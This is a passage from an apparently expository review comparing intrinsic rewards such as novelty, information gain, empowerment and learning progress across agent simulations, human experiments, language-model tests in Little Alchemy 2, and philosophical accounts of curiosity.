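| Sink | 50 extra one-way routes lead into it from elsewhere |
| Source | 50 extra one-way routes lead out of it |
| Stochastic | An action may lead to a random neighbouring state |
| Neutral | None |

Each agent started with no knowledge of the maze. As it moved, it updated its estimate of where each action led and planned how to collect the most intrinsic reward. Gruaz and colleagues then measured how many states it had visited, how accurate its world model was, and how evenly it had spread its visits. Spreading visits evenly matters if the maze can change, because an agent that looks everywhere once and then stays in one corner will miss anything that later appears elsewhere.

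Across 135 kinds of maze, information gain was on average the best reward for discovering states and for model accuracy, and novelty was the best for visiting states evenly, but the ranking depended on the maze. In mazes with a sink, agents that sought novelty discovered states fastest, because agents that sought information or surprise tried every action, and many actions returned them to the sink. In mazes with a source room, agents that sought novelty learned less accurate models, because an agent has to keep returning to that room to learn where all its exits lead, and a novelty reward discourages return visits. In mazes with a stochastic room, agents that sought surprise or followed the maximum occupancy principle tended to stay in that room, as expected from the noisy TV problem.

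Performance also depended on the layout of the corridors. In mazes with a small sink and 96 other states, novelty was one of the best rewards when those states formed a line, but one of the worst for discovery and model accuracy when they formed a branching tree. A novelty-seeking agent may prefer a familiar action that leads to a rarely visited state over an action it has never tried, so it can miss whole branches.

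An agent whose reward weighted novelty and information gain equally came close to the best score on all three measures in every kind of maze. An agent with more weight on information gain also did well at finding a prize that was there from the start, reaching one that appeared later at an announced location, and finding one that appeared later without any announcement.

"Close to the best" here means close to the best of the six rewards tested. For each kind of maze, Gruaz and colleagues gave the best reward a score of 0 and the worst a score of 1, so the scores don't measure how much better an ideal explorer could do. Their agents also had perfect memory and planned with a complete model, whereas people seem to rely mostly on simpler habits in complex environments.

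Empowerment did badly everywhere because unexplored places seemed to offer no control, so the agent stayed where it had been, usually in the sink. When Gruaz and colleagues gave the agent the true model of the maze, it spent most of its time in the source room, where it had the most options. They conclude that a naive estimate of empowerment is useless for exploration, but that empowerment may still be useful for its original purpose of seeking control.

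### Lava and ice

Mantiuk and colleagues built a grid of ice and lava where, unlike in these mazes, an agent could die and not just waste time. The agent started in a corner, behind a narrow gap between walls and lava. A larger area lay beyond the gap, and the agent could reach it by a shortcut over slippery ice or by a longer but more reliable route.

Mantiuk and colleagues ran each agent five times for 10,000 steps. The information seeker discovered the most but often died, whereas the empowerment seeker never left its starting state and never died. A third agent, rewarded with the sum of the other two agents' rewards, explored most of the grid and avoided the ice once it learned that it couldn't control where it slid. It had the highest ratio of discoveries to deaths.

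Empowerment failed alone but helped when added to information gain, probably because of the relative sizes of the two rewards. The agent could turn left, turn right or move forward, so its empowerment over one step could never exceed log₂ 3, or 1.58 bits. The agent also learned fast, so it gained most of its information from the first try of an action. In a world of 1,000 states, its formula gives an expected information gain of about 9.8 bits for an untried action and less than 0.1 bits after one try with a reliable result. Information gain therefore dominated the sum where the agent had something new to try, and empowerment dominated it elsewhere.

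The same sum of information gain and estimated empowerment could fail with an agent that learns more slowly. In the four-room world, the lamp room would score 0.93 bits, almost all from estimated empowerment, and the new room only 0.28 bits, all from information gain, so an agent that looked one step ahead would stay in the lamp room. A designer who adds the two rewards therefore has to decide how much weight to give each.

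Mantiuk and colleagues repeated the test with Dreamer, an agent that learns its own representation of the world from images. The sum had a similar but smaller advantage. They then trained Dreamer agents on intrinsic rewards alone in four simpler kinds of world, which were either harmful or harmless and either predictable or partly random. After training, the agents had to earn task rewards in new layouts. Those trained on novelty or information gain did best in the predictable worlds, and those trained on empowerment did best in the random ones. Agents trained on a combination of information gain and empowerment generally did at least as well as those trained on either alone.

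In Dreamer, the novelty-seeking agent's representation kept changing as it learned, so a familiar place could count as new. The agent could earn rewards without going anywhere, and it had the least varied observations and actions. In predictable worlds, the empowerment-seeking agent avoided walls and lava, which left more paths open to it. In random worlds, it had to keep moving to maintain its control, so it explored more.

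### Why the two studies favour different combinations

Gruaz and colleagues favour combining novelty with information gain, while Mantiuk and colleagues favour combining empowerment with information gain. The results don't contradict each other, because neither study tested the other's combination.

The maze and grid-world tests also used different measures of success. The mazes had no fatal mistakes, so a reward for avoiding uncontrollable places would mostly have kept the agent away from states it needed to visit. In the grid world, the uncontrollable places were icy and next to the lava. A novelty bonus doesn't help an agent avoid ice, because the bonus doesn't depend on how much control the agent has.

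The ratio of discoveries to deaths also favours caution. An agent that finds 200 states and dies 20 times has the same ratio as one that finds 20 and dies twice. If deaths don't matter, as in a simulation that restarts at once, the first agent is the better explorer, and information gain alone would have been the best reward in the grid world. If each death destroys an expensive robot, the second may be preferable. A combination of all three rewards might do well in both settings, but neither study tested one.

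### A noisy television for people

Researchers have long believed that people don't have the noisy TV problem. *Novelty as a drive of human exploration in complex stochastic environments* (Modirshanechi, Lin and colleagues, 2025) tested this belief with a maze of pictures. Participants saw one picture at a time and clicked one of three discs below it to go to another.

The maze had 61 states. Six pictures formed a path to a goal, and at each of them one disc led onwards and another led back to one of two trap pictures. At the fourth picture, the remaining disc led to a random one of 50 other pictures. From any of these, two discs led to another random picture and the third led back to the path. This part of the maze resembles a television with a button for changing the channel.

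The other three states were goals, worth 2, 3 and 4 Swiss francs. Participants knew this and had to reach a goal five times, but they did not know that only one of the three was within practical reach. Of the 57 people in the analysis, this was the 2-franc goal for 21, the 3-franc goal for 19 and the 4-franc goal for 17.

During their first search for a goal, people learned to avoid the traps but became more attracted to the random pictures. The share of time they spent in the random part rose by about 14 percentage points from the first half of the search to the second (95% confidence interval 7 to 20).

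After finding a goal, people searched longer if it was worth less. The value of the goal had a correlation of about −0.5 with both the length of the search and the share of time spent in the random part. In the 2-franc group, the searches did not get clearly shorter over the next four rounds. Some people in the 4-franc group also kept visiting the random pictures, although they already knew the way to the best prize. When asked to draw a map afterwards, 30 of the 57 participants correctly drew the whole path from the traps to the last picture before the goal, so most had not simply got lost.

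Modirshanechi and colleagues then fitted four models to people's clicks. All four included the money, and three added an intrinsic reward, one for novelty, one for information gain and one for surprise. The fourth explored only because it began with optimistic value estimates for untried actions. They fitted each model to two thirds of the participants and tested its predictions on the rest. The novelty model was the best for most people, and the information-gain model came second. The novelty model predicted just over 40% of clicks in the first round and more than 60% in the fifth, compared with 33% for guessing. Simulated novelty seekers also matched people most closely on 43 summary statistics, such as the time they spent in the random part.

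The 2-franc group is weak evidence for an intrinsic motive because its members knew that better prizes existed, and the 50 random pictures were an obvious place to look for them. Modirshanechi and colleagues accept that it was rational to keep searching but think that people searched the random part too much. The 4-franc group is better evidence because its members had nothing more to gain, but it was the smallest group and the least attracted to the random part.

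The result also depends on how many different things there were to see. Each of the 50 pictures stayed fairly new for a long time, as did the patterns on the panel of 100 lights. The original static room had only two colours, so a novelty seeker would soon lose interest in it, and people might too.

### Learning progress

In other experiments, people received feedback on their predictions, so they could notice when they had stopped learning. Ten, Kaushik and colleagues (2021), in *Humans monitor learning progress in curiosity-driven exploration*, showed 382 people four families of cartoon monsters and asked them to guess which of two foods each monster liked. In the easiest family, one visible feature determined the answer. The second family also had an irrelevant feature, and the third required people to combine two features. In the fourth, the answers were random.

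After 15 compulsory guesses about each family, participants made 250 more about whichever families they chose. The researchers had told 196 of them to learn as much as possible about all four families and to expect a test, and had given the other 186 no such goal.

The people with the learning goal spent 36.9% of their guesses on the random family, well above the 25% expected by chance. The others spent 23.4% on it and preferred the easiest family. So a person can keep returning to noise without seeking variety. Someone trying to learn everything may take persistent errors as a sign that more work is needed.

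Ten and colleagues modelled the appeal of each family as

$$U = w_{PC} \times PC + w_{LP} \times LP$$

where $PC$ is the share of correct guesses in the last 15 attempts at that family and $LP$ is the change in that share between the earlier and later part of those attempts. The weights $w$ differ between people. For example, someone who likes a challenge has a negative $w_{PC}$.

They compared models by AIC, a score that penalises extra parameters and is better when lower. The model with both terms averaged 492, compared with 693 for random choice. It was best for 71% of the people with the learning goal and 74% of the others. On average, it beat each person's next-best model by more than 21 points, a large difference on this scale.

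The weights also predicted how much people learned. Among those whose choices depended mainly on learning progress, 64% mastered all three learnable families, compared with 35% of those who mainly sought low success rates. The second group increasingly chose the random family over the hardest learnable one. But Ten and colleagues formed these groups after the experiment, from people's own choices, so the comparison can't show that attention to progress caused the better results, since people who learn quickly also have more progress to respond to.

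In *Contributions of expected learning progress and perceptual novelty to curiosity-driven exploration*, Poli, Meyer and colleagues (2022) separated the decision to leave an activity from the choice of what to do next. Their 55 participants guessed where a cartoon character would reappear from behind a hedge, and could switch among three characters at any time. One character's positions varied widely around a fairly stable average, another's varied little around an average that often changed, and the third was in between on both.

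People tended to stay with a character while they were improving. An increase of one standard deviation in learning progress reduced the chance of leaving at any moment by about 12% (95% confidence interval 4% to 20%), while novelty had no clear effect. Novelty mattered more than expected learning progress when people chose the next character. An increase of one standard deviation in a character's relative novelty multiplied the odds of choosing it by 2.39, compared with 1.27 for expected learning progress. Novelty's influence declined as the game went on. People did not get better at predicting the character with the widely varying positions, and they liked it least.

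Novelty may therefore attract people to an activity, and learning progress may keep them there. Poli, Meyer and colleagues (2024), in *Exploration in 4‐year‐old children is guided by learning progress and novelty*, ran a touchscreen version of the experiment with 102 four-year-olds, who also tended to choose activities that were more novel and offered more progress.

These results seem to conflict with the noisy television experiment on people, who stayed attracted to randomness. The tasks may explain the difference. The random pictures were varied and might have led to a better prize, and nobody had to predict them. A character behind a hedge looks the same every time, and the player can tell from each wrong guess how little they have learned.

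Both novelty and learning progress are hard to measure in such experiments. Ten and colleagues left novelty out of their main model because, in their task, it depended only on a person's past choices. Someone who sticks with one family out of habit makes the others more novel, so using novelty to explain the choices is circular. When Ten and colleagues added a familiarity term, the other two terms remained important.

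Researchers disagree about the formula for learning progress. Poli and colleagues subtracted the latest prediction error from the previous one. If a player misses by 10 units and then by 4, progress is 6. If the character then moves to a new area and the player misses by 30, progress is −26, and the formula predicts that the player will want to leave just when there is something new to learn. In *Why learning progress needs absolute values*, Chartouny, Girard and Khamassi (2024) propose ignoring the sign, so that any large change in error makes an activity attractive. They call for new experiments to distinguish between the versions.

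### Empowerment in a creative game

None of these experiments tested empowerment, and their tasks gave people little opportunity to increase their options. *Empowerment contributes to exploration behaviour in a creative video game* (Brändle, Stocks and colleagues, 2023) used Little Alchemy 2, an online game that starts with water, fire, earth and air. Players combine two elements at a time to try to make a new one. For example, fire and earth make lava, and lava and sea make primordial soup. The game has 720 elements, and only 3,452 of the 259,560 possible combinations work.

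The data came from 29,493 players, who on average tried 158 combinations and found 51 elements. Brändle and colleagues measured an element's empowerment by how many others it can help make. The element "human" can help make 83 others, while "alien" can help make only one, a UFO. On the logarithmic scale of the original formula, their empowerment would be 6.4 bits and 0 bits.

Players tended to use a new element immediately if it had high empowerment (slope 0.47, compared with 0.04 for simulated random play). They were also more likely to continue playing after making empowering elements (coefficient 0.41), but less likely after merely successful combinations (−0.31). Brändle and colleagues suggest that people like to stop after a success. The best description of players' choices included both empowerment and a preference for elements they had rarely used.

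Players can't know in advance what an element will lead to, so they have to guess from what they know about the world. When Brändle and colleagues tested this with a version of the game in which the elements had no recognisable meaning, the effect of empowerment disappeared. People can therefore avoid the problem of the untried box when the box resembles something familiar. For example, someone who has never combined a human with anything in the game still expects humans to be useful.

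It is less clear whether these players wanted empowerment for its own sake. A player who wants to collect as many elements as possible should also prefer those that lead to many others. Such a player would also keep playing after finding a promising element, so the decision to continue doesn't distinguish the two motives. The measure also counts combinations with elements that the player doesn't have yet, so it is closer to an element's long-term potential than to the player's present control.

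Brändle and colleagues present empowerment as an exploration strategy. Gruaz and colleagues cite the same study as an example of seeking control, which they distinguish from exploration. Control and exploration are hard to separate in this game because a player gains new options only by discovering elements. A version of the game would separate them if it offered a choice between a new element with no further uses and a familiar one that opened up many known combinations.

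### Adults, children and agents in an open world

*Intrinsically motivated humans and agents in open-world exploration* (Lidayan, Du and colleagues, 2026) compared people with artificial agents in the survival game Crafter. In the study, 24 adults and 26 children aged 8 to 12 played for up to 20 minutes, with no stated objective and no visible score. The adults took an average of 2,700 actions and the children 1,300.

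Each agent trained for a million steps. One kind received a reward for the entropy of the states it visited, and another received one based on information gain. For comparison, a third kind received a reward for each achievement, such as making a pickaxe, and a fourth acted at random.

Adults explored further than both kinds of agent with an intrinsic reward, on all five measures. Children did about as well as the agents with the information-based reward, except that they covered more of the map. People began with much more knowledge than the agents, since they could recognise a tree and guess that it might provide wood. Most of the children and about half of the adults had also played Minecraft, a similar game, although Lidayan and colleagues found that this made little difference. The comparison therefore doesn't show whether the adults had better motives or just knew more.

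Lidayan and colleagues also calculated how much entropy, information gain and empowerment each person's play produced. Adults who reached more achievements had higher values of all three. Among children, achievements rose with entropy and empowerment but not with information gain, perhaps because children tried many actions that had no effect.

These correlations are weak evidence about motives, partly because of how the researchers calculated empowerment and information gain. They added up a player's empowerment over all the situations the player had experienced, so someone who has learned to produce two different outcomes in each of 20 situations scores 20 bits, twice as much as someone who has done so in ten. Reaching an achievement often creates new situations, because it changes what the player is carrying. A player who makes more tools will therefore tend to have higher empowerment,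 whatever the reason for making them. The researchers based "information gain" on how often a player had tried each action in each situation, as in one of Dai and Gopnik's experiments, which makes it closer to a novelty bonus.

Entropy rose quickly at first and then levelled off, while empowerment rose steadily. Lidayan and colleagues suggest that variety may guide exploration early on and control later. That would fit with Poli and colleagues' finding that novelty loses influence over time, but both patterns could also arise because a player runs out of new things to see.

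The children's remarks to themselves suggest a motive that none of the three quantities measures. Among the ten children who talked enough to analyse, those who more often stated a goal, such as getting a tree, earned more achievements per game (a correlation of 0.80). Asking questions showed no such correlation. The sample is tiny, and children who were already doing well may have had more goals to talk about.

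### Language models

Pan, Xie and Wilson (2025), in *Large Language Models Think Too Fast To Explore Effectively*, had four language models play Little Alchemy 2 and compared them with the players studied by Brändle and colleagues. At each turn, a model received the rules, its current elements and a history of its attempts, then chose two elements to combine.

| Player | Elements found |
|---|---|
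| Llama 3.1 8B | 9 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 25 |
| GPT-4o | 35 |
| People | 42 |
| o1 | 177 |

Each model had 500 attempts. The figure for people covers their first 500, but 90% of people stopped before that. The three weaker models therefore did even worse compared with people than the table suggests, and o1's lead is partly due to its making more attempts. o1 found about 0.35 elements per attempt, compared with 0.32 for people over all their play, though it kept up that rate as new elements became harder to find. The models' training data may also have included lists of the game's combinations, which would help them without any exploration.

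The three weaker models mostly favoured elements they had seldom used and gave almost no weight to empowerment. Making their output more random reduced repetition but did not change either pattern. o1 gave empowerment more weight than people did.

Pan and colleagues looked for an explanation inside the larger Llama model, which processes its input through a series of layers. In layer 2 they found a feature that correlated with uncertainty (0.73), and in layer 72 they found one that correlated with empowerment (0.55). The feature that best predicted the model's choices was in layer 1. They concluded that the model makes its decision before it has processed empowerment, hence "too fast" in the title.

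The evidence for this explanation is incomplete. Switching off the empowerment feature reduced the model's use of empowerment, which suggests that the late layers still influence its choices. Switching off the uncertainty feature made most of the model's moves invalid, so Pan and colleagues could not measure the effect on its strategy. The success of o1, which reasons at length before answering, fits the explanation, but they did not examine its layers. All four models date from 2024. Current models are far more capable, so these scores are a poor guide to how they explore.

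Models can also be compared with people through conversation. In one test in *The Curious Case of Curiosity across Human Cultures and LLMs* (2025), a model receives a statement, such as one about the social rituals around football matches in Brazil, and annotators record whether it replies with a genuine request for information. A question about popular football traditions counts, but a reply in which the model says it is intrigued and then describes the chanting and dancing does not.

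This is a sensible distinction, because a model can easily write what an interested person would write. For the same reason, a high score on a curiosity questionnaire would be weak evidence that a model is curious. Asking a question is slightly better evidence, but a model may ask one only because its training rewarded it for keeping conversations going. A stronger test would be whether the model asks more about things it doesn't know and uses the answers.

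### What a good fit shows about a motive

The experiments on people support different rewards, partly because they compared different ones:

| Study | Candidates | Best description |
|---|---|---|
| Modirshanechi and colleagues | Novelty, information gain, surprise, optimism alone | Novelty |
| Ten and colleagues | Success rate, learning progress | Both together |
| Poli and colleagues | Novelty, learning progress, random switching | Progress and time for leaving, novelty and expected progress for the next choice |
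| Brändle and colleagues | Empowerment, preference for seldom-used elements | Both together |

These studies can show only that a model is better than the alternatives it was compared with. None of them compared empowerment with learning progress, for example, so they can't show which of the two better explains human exploration.

Gruaz and colleagues suggest another reason for the disagreement. If curiosity serves some further purpose, such as finding food, the most useful reward depends on the environment, and people may adapt to each experiment. An earlier study found that novelty best explained people's exploration, but Gruaz and colleagues point out that its maze was similar to their line of states, where novelty does well. They recommend repeating the study with a branching maze. If people still sought novelty where it works badly, this would be better evidence of a general drive.

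Different rewards can also be hard to tell apart. When Gruaz and colleagues calculated all six for an agent that moved at random through an unfamiliar maze, surprise, information gain and the occupancy reward correlated with one another at 0.87 or higher. A brain signal that followed one of them would follow the others almost as well. But agents that pursued these rewards behaved differently. In a maze with one room of each type, agents seeking surprise eventually gathered in the stochastic room, while those seeking information gain ended up moving almost at random because they had nothing left to learn. An experiment can therefore separate the rewards if it includes places where they lead to different choices.

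Modirshanechi and colleagues designed the noisy-television experiment for people in this way. They also generated artificial data from each of their models and confirmed that their analysis could identify which model had produced it. But their models with intrinsic rewards had 27 adjustable parameters. The researchers describe these models, including the novelty model, as ways of summarising behaviour rather than theories of how people think.

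We also can't tell from a good fit why someone follows a pattern. Suppose a person in the picture maze always clicks towards the pictures they have seen least. They may enjoy new pictures, or they may use "try what you haven't tried" as a rule for finding money. The novelty model would fit both people equally well, but only the first would be intrinsically motivated in the psychologists' sense. An experimenter could tell them apart by announcing that no prizes were left and letting people continue for as long as they liked. Someone looking for money should stop, while someone who enjoyed the pictures should carry on until the pictures became familiar.

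## What the reward functions leave out of curiosity

A reward can predict people's choices fairly well and still leave out much of what they mean by being curious. Ady and colleagues argue that most machine rewards do. Their argument concerns specific curiosity, the desire to know one particular thing, and runs as follows:

1. A curious person knows that something is missing from their knowledge, and the situation that raises the question is not the one that answers it.
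2. Such a person therefore heads for the answer, stops when they have it, drops the question if something distracts them, seeks out new questions, and builds on what they already know.
3. An intrinsic reward pays an agent for being in a situation, so the agent learns to return to that situation or to similar ones.
4. An agent that keeps returning lacks most of the properties in the second step.

### Known unknowns

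For the first step, Ady and colleagues borrow the philosopher Ilhan Inan's term "inostensible concept," meaning a concept of something one does not know. In a detective story by G. K. Chesterton, for example, a room has an odd splash of dark fluid on its white wallpaper. Readers know what fluids and walls are, so they can wonder how the fluid got there, but they can't find out until the next page, when a waiter explains that two clergymen threw soup at the wall.

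Ady and colleagues argue that a creaking floorboard is not a counterexample, because the person's knowledge changes with each step. Someone who wonders whether their own step made the noise will step on the same spot again, and after three or four creaks they have good evidence that they didn't have after one. Reinforcement learning usually relies on states that repeat, but here only the state of the room repeats.

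Inan (2016) points out in *Curiosity and Ignorance* that awareness of ignorance doesn't motivate anyone until it arouses curiosity. Most people know that they don't know their neighbour's shoe size, but they aren't curious about it. An agent that could list everything it didn't know would still need something, perhaps a reward, to make one item matter more than the rest.

### The evidence for the five properties

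The properties in the second step are what Ady and colleagues call directedness, cessation when satisfied, transience, voluntary exposure and coherent long-term learning. The evidence is stronger for some of these than for others.

There is good evidence that curiosity is directed at particular information. In one experiment, more people used the stairs when researchers put a trivia question beside a lift, with a notice that the answer was in the stairwell.

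Few researchers have tested whether an answer ends curiosity, perhaps because it seems obvious that it does. In one study, people who saw only a blurred picture reported more curiosity than people who saw the blurred picture and then the clear version. In another, people who had been curious about one trivia question were more likely to be curious about the next, even if they had received the answer to the first. Ady and colleagues interpret this as new curiosity in a mind still prepared for it, not as the first curiosity persisting.

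Transience means that curiosity lapses when people are distracted. In experiments by Golman, Loewenstein and colleagues, people did more to get a puzzle's solution when it was offered immediately than when it was offered 24 hours later. This is only partial evidence of transience, because the later offer reminded people of the puzzle.

In four experiments by Bowen Ruan and colleagues, most participants chose not to be teased with missing information before receiving it, although the popularity of mystery novels suggests that people willingly make themselves curious.

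Coherent long-term learning means that curiosity favours questions connected to what a person already knows, and so helps build lasting interests. In another of Ruan's experiments, people who watched a gift card emerge slowly from an envelope came to think better of the shop than people who saw the whole card immediately. Liking a shop is very different from building expertise, and Ady and colleagues say more research is needed.

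### Reactivity and detachment

*Prototyping three key properties of specific curiosity in computational reinforcement learning* (Ady, Günther and colleagues, 2022) illustrates the third step with a photograph of a mug whose writing is partly out of view. The next page shows the mug from another angle. A curious reader turns the page, but an agent rewarded for seeing the first photograph would learn to keep looking at it.

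One problem with such rewards is that they are reactive. The agent receives a reward for a new state only after observing it, when it is no longer new. In the four-room world, an agent that learns only from rewards it has received has no reason to open the door to the new room until it has done so by chance.

The other problem is detachment, in which an agent leaves the edge of unexplored territory and never goes back. Suppose two long corridors lead out of a hub. An agent with a novelty bonus explores a third of the left corridor, then wanders into the right one. When it returns to the hub, the near end of the left corridor is familiar and offers little reward. The agent has already used up the bonuses that might have led it back to the unexplored part.

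Rewards that fade with experience give an agent no reason to check whether a familiar place has changed. Richard Sutton's Dyna-Q+, from 1990, is an exception because its bonus for a state grows with the time since the agent's last visit. After a long absence, even a familiar place would become attractive again.

### The bookstore agent

Ady and colleagues built an agent to show that a machine could have some of the missing properties. It behaves like a reader with a favourite bookstore. It moves on an 11-by-11 grid that contains no task reward, and it can stay put or move sideways, up or diagonally up. Moving off the top returns it to its home, the middle of the bottom row. The central square is the bookstore. Each visit there makes the agent curious and creates a target, which represents an answer, on a random square near the top.

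The agent keeps two sets of values. While it is curious, it follows temporary values, which it calculates from a cost of 1 per step until it reaches the target. These lead it there directly (directedness), and the program deletes them on arrival (cessation when satisfied). At other times it mostly follows its persistent values, with some random moves. After each step from square $x$ to square $x'$, the persistent value of $x$ moves by 1% of

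$$\delta = R + \gamma V(x') - \big[V(x) + V_{\text{curious}}(x)\big]$$

where $R$ is the task reward, always 0 here, $V$ is the persistent value and $V_{\text{curious}}$ is the temporary one. Temporary values are negative, so subtracting them raises the persistent value. If the temporary value of a square is −3 and all persistent values are still 0, $\delta$ is 3 and the square gains 0.03. The bookstore gains most because every search begins there, and the agent comes to prefer it (voluntary exposure).

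In 30 runs of 5,000 steps, the bookstore ended up with the highest value and the targets stayed close to 0. Ady (2023), in *Specific Machine Curiosity*, gives the average number of targets each version of the agent reached, not counting repeat visits to the same target:

| Version of the agent | Targets reached |
|---|---|
| Complete | 362.9 |
| Without directedness | 1.2 |
| Without cessation when satisfied | 1.0 |
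| Without voluntary exposure | 54.2 |
| Without the cost per step | 22.3 |
| With a reward at the target instead of the cost | 368.3 |

The complete agent reached a target about every 14 steps, while the shortest possible round trip takes 11. Without directedness, it circled through arbitrary squares whose value kept growing, and in nearly half the runs it reached no target. Without cessation, it went to its first target and stayed there for the remaining 4,996 steps. Without voluntary exposure, it still walked straight to each target but found the bookstore only by chance. Without the penalty, it had no values to follow, so it moved at random.

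The three properties clearly depend on one another in this program, but the agent had a perfect map, and a hand-written module specified when it should be curious and where the answer was. The agent learned only its preference for the bookstore. Even this learning was unreliable. In a grid 101 squares wide with no fixed home to return to, the agent could get stuck among squares that had gained value during an earlier search. Ady and colleagues left transience and long-term learning for later work.

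A more basic limitation is that the agent moved like a curious reader but learned nothing by reaching a target, because it already knew the whole grid. An agent with an information-gain reward does learn, but not in order to answer a particular question.

### Planning, returning and setting goals

Planning is the most direct way to overcome reactivity, because an agent with a world model can estimate what it would learn somewhere before going there. In the four-room world, it can calculate that the new room offers the most information and plan a route to the door. Ady and colleagues acknowledge that agents using Model-Based Active Exploration already plan in this way to reach novel events. Reactivity therefore comes from how some agents use their intrinsic rewards, not from every intrinsic reward.

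Expected information gain also has a form of cessation, since it nearly vanishes once the agent knows how a box works. It isn't specific, though, because the same amount of information about any other box would earn the same reward. A designer could make it specific by counting only information about one question, such as what the left button does. The agent would then ignore other information and stop when it had the answer, but a person or another mechanism would have to choose the question.

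Go-Explore deals with detachment by storing promising states, returning directly to one of them, and exploring from there. In the corridor example, it could return to where it had left off. Ady and colleagues regard this as a useful but interim measure, because the agent still has no specific target for its search.

Agents that set their own goals come closer to having a question. *Curiosity and Metacognition* (2026) calls this "autotelic" curiosity. One such agent, IMAGINE, invents goals by recombining words it has already learned. Similarly, a person who understands "dark fluid" and "wall" can form a question about the two together. An agent may also stop pursuing a goal when it succeeds (cessation) or when the goal has taken too long (part of transience). However, an agent could achieve a goal such as opening a red door without wanting to know anything.

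A stopping rule does not guarantee better exploration. *Satisfied, Not Solving* (2026) tested rewards that fade when the agent satisfies a need and then build up again, as hunger does. Agents whose needs returned took a median of 311,832 steps to solve the task for the first time, compared with 283,424 for agents whose needs did not return, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.708). These agents' speed came from one-time rewards for subgoals. Curiosity about a question isn't much like hunger, because it doesn't normally return a few hours after the question is answered.

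### Interest and deprivation written as rewards

One way to write Litman's deprivation curiosity, in which not knowing is unpleasant, as a reward function is to give a reward of −1 for every step until the answer arrives. Suppose a mystery novel takes three steps to read. Opening it gives a total reward of −3 and declining gives 0, so an agent that maximises reward never opens the book. If it could not avoid the book, it would read as fast as possible, but it would never look for a mystery to read.

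The bookstore agent avoids this result only because its unusual learning rule subtracts the negative values instead of adding them. If the agent had counted the penalty as ordinary reward, the bookstore's value would have become negative and the agent would have learned to stay away.

A bonus for the answer also solves the problem. With a bonus of 5, the novel is worth −3 + 5 = +2, and the agent opens it. On this model, people seek out puzzles because they expect the pleasure of the solution to outweigh the discomfort of waiting for it. The model makes some further predictions:

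- **Long mysteries.** A ten-step novel is worth −10 + 5 = −5, so the agent declines it. But if it has somehow read six steps, the remaining four are worth −4 + 5 = +1, and it finishes a book that it would not have started.
- **Doubtful answers.** If the three-step novel might end on a cliffhanger, it is worth opening only if the chance of an answer is above 60%.
- **Unfamiliar puzzles.** An agent that has never experienced the bonus may estimate it at 0 and decline, and so never discover that it was wrong.

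The last prediction could explain why so many of Ruan's participants declined. Ady and colleagues suggest that people learn to like particular kinds of puzzle by experience, and that the experiments were too unfamiliar. Ruan's group suggests instead that people who enjoy mysteries can control when they get the answer. This explanation also fits the model, since control can shorten the wait.

The transience of curiosity is a problem for the deprivation reward. If distraction ends the penalty, a reader one step into the novel incurs a further penalty of 2 by reading on to the answer but none by watching television. With no bonus, the agent scores higher by forgetting the question. With the bonus of 5, finishing is worth +3, so it keeps reading. An agent penalized only for discomfort would learn to do whatever ends it soonest, which may not be gaining knowledge.

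Interest curiosity needs no penalty for waiting. If the answer brings a reward of 2, the novel is again worth +2. The interested agent and the agent with deprivation plus a bonus make the same choice, although by Litman's account the first should enjoy the reading and the second should be uncomfortable until the end. The bookstore experiments showed that this difference may have little effect on behaviour. Replacing the penalty with a reward at the target changed the number of targets from 362.9 to 368.3, and with the same random numbers the two agents made identical moves for the first 1,071 steps.

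Even a negative reward does not reliably represent discomfort. Suppose the agent has three steps to fill and can either read the novel, for a total reward of 2, or do nothing, for a total of 0. Adding 1 to the reward for every step, whatever the agent does, raises these totals to 5 and 3. None of the rewards is now negative, but the gap between the totals is still 2, so the agent makes the same choice.

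A single number also merges the wanting and liking that Litman kept apart. A wanting of 4 and a liking of 1 give the same total as a wanting of 1 and a liking of 4, but Litman would call only the second combination interest. A designer could preserve the distinction by keeping two numbers and letting them affect different things, such as how urgently the agent searches and how much it values the result.

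### Whether curiosity aims at information, belief or knowledge

So far, "the answer" has meant whatever ends the search. Philosophers disagree about what that has to be, and so do psychologists. Nagel (2023), in *Knowledge and surprise*, lists some psychologists who think curiosity aims at information, others who think it aims at knowledge, and several who mention both.

Raw information is the weakest candidate for a curiosity reward. White noise contains a lot of information in the technical sense, but people find it boring, presumably because they can't learn anything from it.

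Peter Carruthers argues that a creature must have at least a simple concept of something to want it. This is a problem for the obvious alternative, that curiosity is a desire for knowledge. A bee may have concepts of food and home, but it probably has no concept of knowledge, which would require it to think about its own mind. In *The Contents and Causes of Curiosity* (2024), Carruthers tries to explain curiosity without assuming that cats, rats and bees have self-awareness, since there is no evidence that they do.

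His solution is that curiosity is a questioning attitude, whose content is a question about the world, such as where the hive is, and not a statement about what the bee knows. In an early version of the theory, curiosity set off behaviour that tends to produce knowledge, such as approaching and sniffing, just as fear makes an animal run to safety even if it has no concept of safety. But animals also learn new ways to satisfy their curiosity, so something must reward them when they succeed.

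Carruthers therefore added internal signals that mean "not known" and "learning is happening". A mechanical toy partly resembles a mouse and partly a ball, so a cat's tendencies to pounce on it and to pat it conflict, and neither prevails. The cat investigates cautiously instead, and this switch signals that the object is unknown. When the cat recognises the toy, the conflict ends, which is rewarding. This mechanism is close to Berlyne's conflict theory.

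In *Curious to Know*, Haziza (2022) defends the view that curiosity is a desire to know, refining it to avoid the problems of its simplest version. The philosopher Jennifer Nagel also defends the view, drawing on animal experiments and reinforcement learning. In *Natural curiosity* (2023), she argues that curiosity often begins without an unrecognised object. A sealed envelope on the hall table looks the same on the third day as on the first, but curiosity about its contents grows.

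She also doubts Carruthers's claim that curiosity depends on a person's long-standing interests. In an experiment by Christopher Hsee and Bowen Ruan, people waited for four minutes in a room with some trick pens. Presumably few of them had a long-standing interest in pens, but they clicked the pens that might or might not give an electric shock 4.16 times on average, compared with 1.69 times for pens they knew were harmless and 1.03 times for pens they knew would shock them.

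Nagel's positive case depends on knowledge being factive, meaning that a person can know only what is true. She argues that learning by trial and error tends towards knowledge. False predictions lead to failures that change them, while true ones survive because they are true. Even a program with no curiosity can acquire knowledge this way. AlphaZero received rewards only for winning and losing at chess, and after millions of games its ranking of a move was often stable because the move was the best.

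Nagel thinks curiosity speeds this up by making surprise rewarding. Surprise shows that a prediction was wrong, so an animal that seeks surprise goes where it has something to learn. It needs only the capacity for surprise, not a concept of knowledge. Nagel compares this with thirst. Cells in the brain respond to the concentration of ions, but the function of thirst is to keep the whole body supplied with water. Likewise, curiosity responds to surprise, but its function is to gain knowledge.

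This answers Carruthers's difficulty about bees, but it relies on a different notion of surprise from the one in machine learning. Nagel considers white noise unsurprising because nobody has a particular expectation about the next image. By the usual formula, white noise never stops being surprising, so an agent that seeks surprise gains knowledge only where there is something left to learn. Nagel accepts that artificial agents can get stuck watching a television that shows random images, and suggests that animals seldom encounter anything similar.

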